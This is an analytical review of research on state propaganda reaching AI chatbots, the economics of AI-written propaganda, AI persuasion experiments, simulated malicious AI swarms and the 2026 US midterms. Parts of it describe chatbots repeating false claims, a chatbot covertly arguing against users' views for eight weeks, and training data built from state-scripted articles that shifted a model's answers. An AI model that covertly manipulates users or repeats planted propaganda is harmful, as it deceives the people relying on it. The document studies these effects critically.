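Scoring explains part of the gap. GDI asked, for example, whether Russia had taken control of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation. Many readers would call that a good answer, but GDI counts it as a repetition in its figure of 70%. When Claude repeated a claim, it presented the claim as true in 28% of cases, and Mistral did so in 48%. That is about 20% and 34% of all their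 answers, which is a fairer comparison with the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of questions. GDI deliberately asked about data voids. NewsGuard included prompts from a "malign actor" trying to produce misinformation, some of which tried to get around the chatbots' safeguards. The wording can matter too. When NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten chatbots repeated the false story that he had banned Donald Trump's social media app. When Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, none of the answers cited a Pravda site, according to *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, an appendix to their study. NewsGuard's question implied that the ban had happened and asked the chatbots to explain it. Alyukov and colleagues also ran their test about seven weeks after NewsGuard had publicly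 debunked the story, so there was more reliable material to find.

A simple formula shows how much the mix of questions can change the result:

failure rate = v × p + (1 − v) × q

Here v is the share of questions that fall into a data void, p is the failure rate on those questions, and q is the failure rate on all others. A hypothetical chatbot with p = 70% and q = 2% would fail 70% of the time in an audit made up entirely of data-void questions, 29% if they made up two-fifths of the audit, and about 5% if they made up one-twentieth. A user who never asked a data-void question would see a failure rate of 2%.

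We therefore can't take any of these figures as the chance that an ordinary answer contains propaganda. Google told NPR that the questions in its test were "rare" and did not represent normal use. Google has an interest in saying so, but Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, independently tested five models and found much less Kremlin propaganda than earlier small studies had suggested, especially in answers to the kinds of questions people ordinarily ask about Ukraine.

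Some audits count citations instead of claims, which gives different results again. In FDD's *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026), a researcher describes an audit in which about one in five queries produced a citation of Russian state media. The share rose as the questions went from neutral to biased to malicious. But a chatbot may cite a source to dispute it. Alyukov and colleagues found 34 answers that cited Pravda sites, and only four used the links to support a false claim, though about a third of the other 30 presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives it more credit than it deserves.

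### What does volume add in a data void?

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that their results reflect gaps in reliable information rather than successful grooming. Their main evidence is that chatbots cited Pravda only in response to certain prompts. Of the 34 citations, 20 came in response to prompts about obscure claims, 14 in response to NewsGuard's specific prompts, and none in response to prompts about the three widely debunked claims. They argue that if Pravda had changed the models more generally, chatbots should have cited it across all kinds of question.

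This is reasonable evidence against a broad effect, though it rests on only 13 prompts. But the same error can involve both a data void and manipulation. If a chatbot answers from the only article about an invented event, the error still comes from whoever published the article. The researchers reply that Pravda doesn't seem to aim at data voids, because it translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

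A network that translates everything will sometimes publish the only English article on a minor subject without aiming to, and this will happen more often as it covers more subjects. So volume could help by spreading articles across many topics, even if 1,000 articles on one topic achieve little. But people rarely ask about such minor topics, which is often why nobody else has written about them.

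Blocking the propaganda sites may not help much either. GDI tried an exclusion list of 191 sites on Claude. With the list, these sites appeared in the search results for only one of 34 matched answers, compared with 30 without it. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim was 10 in one condition and 13 in the other, too few to show a difference. The claims may have reached Claude through sites that were not on the list. NewsGuard had predicted this problem because Pravda only republishes stories that are available elsewhere.

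The obvious alternative is to publish accurate material where little exists. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that fact-checks can greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. But fact-checks don't always work quickly. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that several models repeated false claims both before and after it published articles about them.

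### What do models learn from state media?

It is harder to tell whether propaganda has influenced a model through its training data, because most companies don't disclose what they use. DFRLab instead searched the Common Crawl archive, which contained 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Those 40,000 pages are still only about 0.002% of a single monthly release.

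A page in Common Crawl's archive may also never reach a model. DFRLab tested this by giving Meta's Llama 3.1 the opening of an article and checking whether it could complete the rest. It completed an RT article about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The archive also held nearly 10,000 pages from a Doppelgänger site, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of them. Glassbridge, a pro-China network, had built many of its pages in a way that kept the crawler from capturing their content.

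DFRLab couldn't usefully test Pravda itself, because the network published most of its articles after this model's training data ended. DFRLab still predicts that Pravda's content will "almost certainly" skew future models. The evidence doesn't support that much confidence, since the Doppelgänger pages seem to have left no trace in the model. And a model that can finish an RT article won't necessarily present the article's claims as true when someone asks about them.

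There is better evidence for state media in China. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese government had scripted or selected with the 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset derived from Common Crawl. About 3.1 million of the documents (1.64%) shared long passages with the state's articles, 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the subject.

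The researchers then tested whether such text can change a model's answers. They further trained Llama 2, a small model that had seen relatively little Chinese, on different sets of Chinese documents. When they asked in Chinese about China's government, the model trained on 6,400 government-scripted articles gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. Training on other state-controlled news or random Chinese web pages also made the answers more favourable, but by less. When they asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles described China as a democratic country.

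This experiment comes closer than any of the audits to varying volume directly. But 6,400 articles on the open web might not have the same effect. The experiment concentrated them at the end of the model's training, while a commercial model's training data would mix them with far more text of every kind. The 80% figure also measures only how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much.

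Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern in commercial models by asking questions in two languages. A model draws more heavily on Chinese text when someone asks in Chinese, so state media should affect those answers more. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government in 75% of pairs. For questions unrelated to China, they picked the Chinese version about half the time, as expected by chance. Real users' questions about Xi Jinping and the Communist Party produced a similar difference, with a language model as the judge.

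In countries where the press was less free, models gave answers more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. The comparison covered 37 countries that are each home to most of the speakers of their main language.

Most of these audits date from 2023 and 2024, but the pattern has persisted. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, repeated the main tests on current models. Every model still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and the newer ones could complete more phrases from state media. Across 38 countries, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable where the press was less free, with a very strong correlation of −0.89.

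The cross-country correlation doesn't prove that state media caused the difference. People in countries without a free press may write more favourably about their governments out of fear or conviction, and developers may work less on correcting answers in smaller languages. Waight and colleagues accept that the results of each of their studies could have other explanations. The training experiment makes their own explanation more convincing, because it shows that scripted articles can change a model's answers more than other Chinese text does.

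A covert network would struggle to copy this. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites, so most of the state's wording apparently spread because other sites repeated it. China also censors much of the text that would contradict it. Pravda can add English articles about Ukraine but can't remove those published by others. Its best chance may be in languages with little other text online, where Waight and colleagues also expect institutions to have the most influence.

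They think China's influence on the models has probably been unintentional so far. The government was writing for Chinese readers, and the models learned from what it wrote.

### The fake video about James Talarico

One well-timed video can affect chatbots without a flood of articles. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an X account posted a video in which a supposed former student falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. The real former student told fact-checkers he was not the man in the video, according to Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026). Graphika and other researchers linked the video, which was probably AI-generated, to Storm-1516, the Russian operation behind the stories about Zelenskyy's yachts.

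Jessica Brandt writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that more than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day, before X suspended the account. The next morning, NewsGuard asked AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and the AI Overview at the top of Google's search results all repeated the false claim. The AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the claim.

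Breaking news creates a temporary data void, because a rumour can spread before any journalist has checked it. Chatbots do much better with old falsehoods. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that popular chatbots consistently rejected well-known election conspiracy theories. But most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even ones they had made themselves. A chatbot would therefore have struggled to tell that the Talarico video was fake by examining it, and would have had to rely on what people had already written about it.

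It isn't clear whether the operation was trying to influence chatbots, and Brandt thinks it may have benefited from them by accident. She also argues that chatbots helped the claim reach a much broader audience than a social media post could, but nobody has published the number of people who asked about Talarico that morning. Many of them had presumably learned of the false claim already, by seeing or hearing about the video, and the chatbot failed to correct it when they tried to check.

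### From a wrong answer to a changed mind

An audit measures what a chatbot writes when a researcher asks a question. The chatbot changes someone's belief only if that person asks a similar question, gets a wrong answer, and then believes something they would otherwise have rejected. Audits cover only the second of these steps. Experiments show that chatbots can be persuasive in conversation, but a conversation meant to persuade is different from an answer that repeats a false claim in passing.

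Correct answers can change minds too, so we can't tell from the failure rate alone whether a chatbot increases or reduces belief in false stories. Suppose 10,000 people ask about a false story, every answer either repeats or corrects it, and either kind of answer changes the mind of one reader in 20. If 70% of the answers repeat the story, 350 people come to believe it and 150 stop believing it, for a net gain of 200 believers. If 25% repeat it, 125 people start believing it and 375 stop, for a net loss of 250. The same chatbot could therefore help a propagandist on an obscure topic and hurt one on a famous topic.

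The net effect also depends on where people would otherwise have looked. NPR compared chatbots with ordinary search engines, and counted a search as a failure if every relevant link on the first page repeated the false claim uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than the search engines, but the AI summaries above the search results failed more often. People who switch from search links to a chatbot may therefore see fewer false claims, while those who read only the AI summary may see more.

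Researchers could estimate the effect much more accurately if they knew how often people ask about these subjects and what they do with the answers. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish aggregated data on chatbot use. This would at least show whether people other than researchers have asked about Volnoye.

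## What has generative AI changed?

Propagandists can also use language models to write their material. This makes text much cheaper and lets one operator argue individually with thousands of people at once. Researchers have estimated the savings, measured a Russian website's output before and after it adopted AI, and tested how well AI persuades paid volunteers. They know much less about its effect on people who come across it in ordinary life.

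### What does a post cost?

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimated how much AI could save a propagandist. Job advertisements and press reports about Russian troll farms suggested wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 short posts an hour. That works out at an average of 44 cents a post. An AI company would have charged at most about a quarter of a cent for the same amount of text.

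Musser expected most operators to keep a person checking the drafts. AI is then cheaper than human writers if

(w / (αL) + m) / p < w / L

where w is the hourly wage, L is the number of posts a person can write in an hour, α is how many times faster that person can check a draft than write a post, m is the model's fee per draft, and p is the share of drafts good enough to use. Because m is so small, the condition is roughly that α must be greater than 1/p. Someone who checks drafts four times as fast as they write needs at least one usable draft in four. Across all the values Musser considered plausible, the average break-even point was also about one in four.

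Musser's averages imply these costs for a campaign of 10 million posts, if three-quarters of the checked drafts are usable:

| How the operator produces the posts | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| People write every post | $4.4 million |
| AI writes drafts and people check them, at 2023 fees | $1.3 million |
| AI writes drafts and people check them, with free AI | $1.2 million |
| AI posts without any checks, at 2023 fees | $0.1 million |

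Using AI drafts that people check saves about $3 million, although the figure could be anywhere from $430,000 to $9.4 million because wages and working speeds are uncertain. AI fees have fallen a long way since 2023, and even free AI would save only about another $160,000, because most of the remaining money pays the people who check the drafts. Better models save more because their drafts don't need checking.

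However cheap writing becomes, a campaign can't save more than it used to spend on writing. It still needs accounts that platforms don't delete and some way of getting real people to look at the posts. Musser left these costs out of the calculation, but noted that a large network of accounts often costs more to maintain than its content costs to produce. If each post used to cost c to write and d for everything else, then free writing lets the same budget pay for

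1 + c / d

times as many posts. With c at 44 cents and d at 5 cents, output could rise almost tenfold. With d at $2, it could rise by only 22%. The broadband industry's campaign to repeal net neutrality spent about 49 cents per fake comment, but it was supposed to be buying the support of real people, so free text would probably have saved it little.

Writing may never have been the main obstacle for influence operations. Musser estimated from the size of Twitter's released archives that networks linked to Serbia and Saudi Arabia had each posted about 17 million tweets by the end of 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT appeared. Some networks already used simple software, for example to post verses from the Quran.

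According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, 400 people at the Internet Research Agency produced almost 1,000 items a week at their peak during the 2016 campaign. That is about 2.5 items each a week, which Musser's slowest writer would finish in half an hour. The count probably misses much of their work, but if it is even roughly right, they spent most of their time on something other than writing posts.

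AI companies can try to raise operators' costs again by building models that refuse to write propaganda, or by banning people who ask for it. Musser calculated that such controls add little to an operator's costs if anyone can download a slightly worse open model. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models by prompting them to write posts supporting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked sources. The share of answers that did not pass on the harmful claim ranged from 9% to 91% across models. An operator needs only one model that complies, so a company can prevent misuse of its own model without doing much to limit the total supply of propaganda. Monitoring is still useful because it has allowed companies to expose several operations.

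### A propaganda site before and after AI

DC Weekly, the fake American news site that carried the story about Zelenskyy's yacht, offers rare evidence of how AI changed a real operation. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the site copied articles almost word for word from a few outlets, mainly RT and the hyperpartisan American site The Gateway Pundit. It then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite stories, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the switch because the wording suddenly became original and one article included the name of the model that had written it.

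After the switch, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as before. This comparison leaves out the two months before the switch, when output had dropped, because including them would have exaggerated the increase. Wack and colleagues can't rule out that something else changed at the same time, such as the site's budget.

AI seems to have helped partly by giving the operators more articles to choose from. Cheaper writing can't be the whole explanation, because copying an article costs almost nothing. But mainstream stories usually lacked the slant the operators wanted, and the model could add it. The model also translated Russian articles and scored stories for importance, presumably to help the operators decide which to use.

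Wack and colleagues also report that the site's topics became more diverse, with a score that rose from 0.29 to 0.45. They estimated how each article was divided among 28 topics and then calculated its entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the article that deals with topic i. An article about a single topic scores zero, and the score rises as an article mixes more topics. The researchers then averaged the scores, so the result describes how mixed a typical article was rather than how much ground the site covered. A site with 28 articles on 28 different subjects would score zero if every article kept to its subject. The wider choice of sources is better evidence that the site's coverage became broader.

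In a separate analysis, the researchers found that articles in October mentioned guns, crime and international news more often than articles in June. Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, which explains some of the increase, but guns and crime still came up more often after the researchers adjusted for mentions of Israel and Ukraine.

They also tested articles about the war in Ukraine on 880 Americans, using ten from before the switch and ten from after it. Both sets made readers agree more with the articles' main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site about equally credible in both periods. DC Weekly had copied its older articles from other outlets, so the newer ones were being compared with the work of professional partisan news writers, which is a harder test than a comparison with text that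 trolls wrote in a hurry.

Wack and colleagues did not measure whether DC Weekly's own audience grew or changed its mind. The researchers think most of the articles served mainly to make the site look like a real newspaper when it published an invented story, so those articles may not have needed readers. If so, volume helps until the site looks convincingly busy, and further articles add little. AI may also make an exposed site easier to replace. In the months after the BBC exposed DC Weekly, several similar sites appeared, posing as newspapers of other American cities.

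The operators still seem to have taken little care with later sites in the same campaign. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) collected 2,646 French articles from 84 sites, covering the year to December 2025. They found traces of a language model's instructions or comments on 50 of the sites. One article included the model's checklist confirming that the text condemned Emmanuel Macron and was favourable to Vladimir Putin. Some of the extra output was also repetition, since nearly 10% of the articles shared more than half of their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5% in a sample from the French press.

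### Is AI-written propaganda persuasive?

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues describe an early experiment with GPT-3, the predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. They took six articles from covert campaigns linked to Russia or Iran and had GPT-3 write its own versions. In December 2021, they asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with the articles' main claims, such as that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border.

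| What people had read about the topic | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| Any of GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, written from edited instructions | 46.4% |
| The best of three GPT-3 articles written from edited instructions | 52.7% |

The last figure is probably too high, because the researchers picked the best of three similar articles using readers' responses to the same survey, and some of the best article's lead is due to luck. A propagandist would also have to test the articles first to know which one to use.

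GPT-3's unselected articles raised agreement by 19.1 points, compared with 23 for the original articles. A campaign that switched to GPT-3 would therefore have needed about 20% more readers to have the same total effect. AI could more than make up for this if it brought in far more readers, but the experiment didn't test whether it would, because the researchers recruited the readers. They also asked for opinions right after people read an article, often about claims that few of them had probably thought about before.

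Newer models soon became about as persuasive as human writers. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, AI was 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive than people, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the results varied far more than chance would explain, so AI may have been clearly better in some settings and worse in others. The review covers research found by May 2025, and all of the models in it are now out of date.

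### Does conversation work better than publishing?

Unlike an article, a chatbot can respond to each person's objections. In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that further training and better instructions could make chatbots much more persuasive. Quelle and colleagues put the gain at more than 50%. Much of the gain came from filling conversations with factual claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found AI nearly twice as persuasive as professional canvassers. These improvements in quality are still small compared with the differences in how many people see a message.

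In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots can also get people to act. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, some people talked to an AI model that tried to persuade them to sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or child poverty, while a control group discussed a neutral topic with one. Signing meant going to another website and entering a name and email address. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

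The conversations lasted about seven minutes on average. At the higher rate, the AI needed about five conversations, or 36 minutes of people's attention, to gain one extra signature. Software can hold any number of these conversations at once, unlike a team of canvassers. But people have to be willing to talk, and the researchers had paid their participants. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that getting exposure or engagement may be the main bottleneck.

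They also found no sign that the methods that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. Facts changed attitudes most but produced the fewest signatures. Most persuasion research may therefore be a poor guide to behaviour, but the evidence is weaker than it might seem from the number of participants, because the correlations compare only 15 versions of the conversation in one experiment and eight in the other. The approximate 95% confidence intervals are therefore wide, from −0.47 to 0.55 and from −0.60 to 0.79, and a fairly strong relationship remains possible.

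The AI changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but it gained signatures mainly from people who did, which may be the more useful finding for a propagandist. If this holds elsewhere, conversation could help a campaign get its sympathisers to act without winning over anyone else. Signing a petition is easy, though, and getting someone to join a protest or change their vote may take much more.

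In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Yamil Velez, Semra Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested a chatbot that, for eight weeks, covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Opinion moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation openly meant to persuade.

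This is strong evidence against the idea that a long campaign must have a large effect. The likely reason is that people paid less attention to the argument in the covert condition. They were presumably using the chatbot for something else and met the argument only in passing, while people in the open conversation spent the whole time on the policy. But the two conditions differ in several ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from secrecy, the length of the arguments or how often people raised the subject. Most propagandists also don't control a chatbot that people use every day.

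### Does limited demand still protect people?

In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that people were too worried about generative AI and misinformation. They reasoned that anyone who wants false stories can already find more than they have time to read, and most other people see very few, so a larger supply should change little. They also thought better quality would matter less than people feared, because crude fakes already satisfy those who want to believe them. They saw little evidence that tailoring messages to individuals would make a big difference.

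Their argument about supply has held up fairly well. AI helped DC Weekly publish more than twice as much, but nobody has shown that the site gained readers, and most of the AI-assisted operations that Graphika examined got little engagement from real people. But the argument is about people choosing what to read, so it doesn't cover a regulator's inbox or a chatbot's search results, where a message can have an effect without anyone wanting to read it.

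The argument about quality has held up less well. In 2023 it was reasonable to doubt that AI would be more persuasive than a skilled person, but in conversation AI now is. Simon, Altay and Mercier can still reply that this advantage has no effect unless someone starts a conversation.

Daniel Schroeder and others think AI will get around this limit by joining conversations that people are already having. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) defines a malicious AI swarm as a system of many AI agents that coordinate, persist over time and adapt to how people respond. The paper distinguishes swarms from the use of AI to write posts and from networks of fake accounts that people manage centrally.

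Suppose an account has spent a year giving good advice in an online gardening group. If it then posts an opinion on an election, members can see it without looking for it, because they already read the group. They also have more reason to trust the account than a stranger would have to trust a video. If a dozen such accounts agree, members may conclude that most gardeners do too.

Some evidence suggests that lasting accounts with real followings get far more engagement than ordinary fake ones. Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop* examined Russian and Chinese fake accounts over three years. The typical account got one like, share or other reaction for every 3 to 50 posts. Each year, however, an average of 15 pro-Russian accounts had tens of thousands of followers, and this group averaged 17 to 22 reactions per post. One of their posts therefore got about as much engagement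 as 50 to 1,100 ordinary posts. Some of those reactions came from other fake accounts. The company's figures also don't show that AI could increase the number of successful accounts from 15 to 15,000.

A swarm would also have limits. People have time for only so many online acquaintances, and several swarms in the same group would compete with each other as well as with its real members. Adapting is also difficult, because the agents can see which posts get replies but not which ones change anybody's mind. They may simply learn to be popular. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* also recognises that people may become more sceptical of what they see online. That would weaken a swarm, but it could also make people suspicious of genuine strangers.

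Schroeder and colleagues accept that there is no clear evidence yet of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale, but they worry that the technology is getting better and easier to obtain. They expect the danger to be greater in places with weak institutions and fragile media, and discuss Mali and Ethiopia as examples. This fits research on radio and television, which found that propaganda had more effect when its audience had few other sources. But AI models have been trained on much less text in many African languages, which may make them worse at imitating local people and at detecting the imitations.

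Known operations look quite different from a swarm. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, reports that propagandists working for the Iranian state used Claude to write up the principles behind their campaigns and help organise the funeral of the Supreme Leader. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to mass-produce articles. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers influence operations and other misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In August, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts from Russia that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. In these cases, AI helped with office work and with keeping up a respectable front, and a count of posts would miss most of that.

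DiResta accepts that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but leaves open whether those campaigns influence public opinion. Some coverage is too quick to infer influence from greater quantity and quality. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) stated that generative AI was making foreign disinformation "far more effective", and quoted Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, on its unprecedented efficiency, speed and scale. Its main example was GoLaxy, a company whose leaked documents suggested that it was building operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Such documents are evidence of what a company was making or trying to sell, but they can't establish whether anyone's opinions in Taiwan changed.

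### A simulated swarm

Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, built an artificial social network to study what a swarm might do. Language models played 10,000 ordinary users and, in half the runs, 1,000 propagandists with a common plan. The researchers repeated each campaign 13 times and compared each run with a matching one that had no propagandists.

Each simulated user held an opinion between 0 and 10. When a user came across a relevant post, the opinion could change by

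Δ = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

where p is how persuasive another language model judged the post to be, τ is the user's trust in its source, r gets smaller when the user sees the same post again, d is the direction in which the post pushes, and γ is how confident the judge was. The remaining terms, u and λ, set how easily that user and that opinion change.

One campaign tried to raise trust in Russia and support for eating insects. Both rose 0.13 points more than they did without the propagandists. A second campaign tried to reduce trust in public institutions, and that trust fell 0.34 points more than it did without the propagandists. By the end, users were writing about Russia roughly three times as often as about insects, even though both opinions moved by the same amount. At least under these rules, a campaign's share of the conversation is a poor measure of its effect on belief.

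All three shifts were statistically significant, but this only means that chance differences between the runs are unlikely to explain them. Olejnik and colleagues state that the simulation does not estimate real-world persuasion. Part of the result also follows from the update rule. If the rule's other terms are positive, a post can move users only in the direction it argues for, so nobody reacts against propaganda from a source they dislike. A change also lasts until another post reverses it, whereas the effects of real political messages often fade within weeks.

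The propagandists were also extremely numerous, at one for every ten ordinary users. On a platform with 50 million people, the same ratio would require 5 million agents, 25 times the size of the Chinese bot farm that X announced in August. The researchers compared 1,000 propagandists with none, so they didn't test whether 1,000 achieve more than 100. They could vary the number in future runs, but the answer would still depend on the update rule. A better rule wouldn't settle whether real people would befriend the agents or how long a platform would take to notice them.

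### The 2026 US midterms

All of these tools were widely available by the American midterm elections on 3 November 2026. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reported in mid-October that, according to people familiar with US intelligence, Russia had been the most aggressive in its online campaigns around the vote, and China and Iran were also active. Officials and researchers feared that foreign states would use AI to plan large campaigns against the election, as they had elsewhere, but it wasn't clear that they were doing so. Mark Warner, the leading Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, was most concerned that AI could help these states choose audiences and make their interference more effective, which is a concern about planning as much as about the number of posts.

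A single fake video about James Talarico reached a large audience and got its accusation into chatbots' answers, which suggests that an operation may need little volume. But the video may have been one success among many failures, since Storm-1516 had doubled its output of stories earlier in the year. Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that the chatbots gave the claim a credibility that a social media post could not have. That is plausible, but the view count and the chatbots' answers don't show whether the video changed any votes.

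Brandt previously directed the Foreign Malign Influence Center, the US intelligence office that tracked such campaigns. In an interview that Jackson and Hendrix conducted with Linvill and Warren, Jackson notes that the government may since have dismantled much of its capacity to monitor influence operations. A shortage of official warnings in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence of an election with few influence operations than it once was. To find out whether the Talarico video changed any votes, researchers would have to compare Texans who saw it with similar Texans who didn't, and know both groups' voting intentions from before 20 October.
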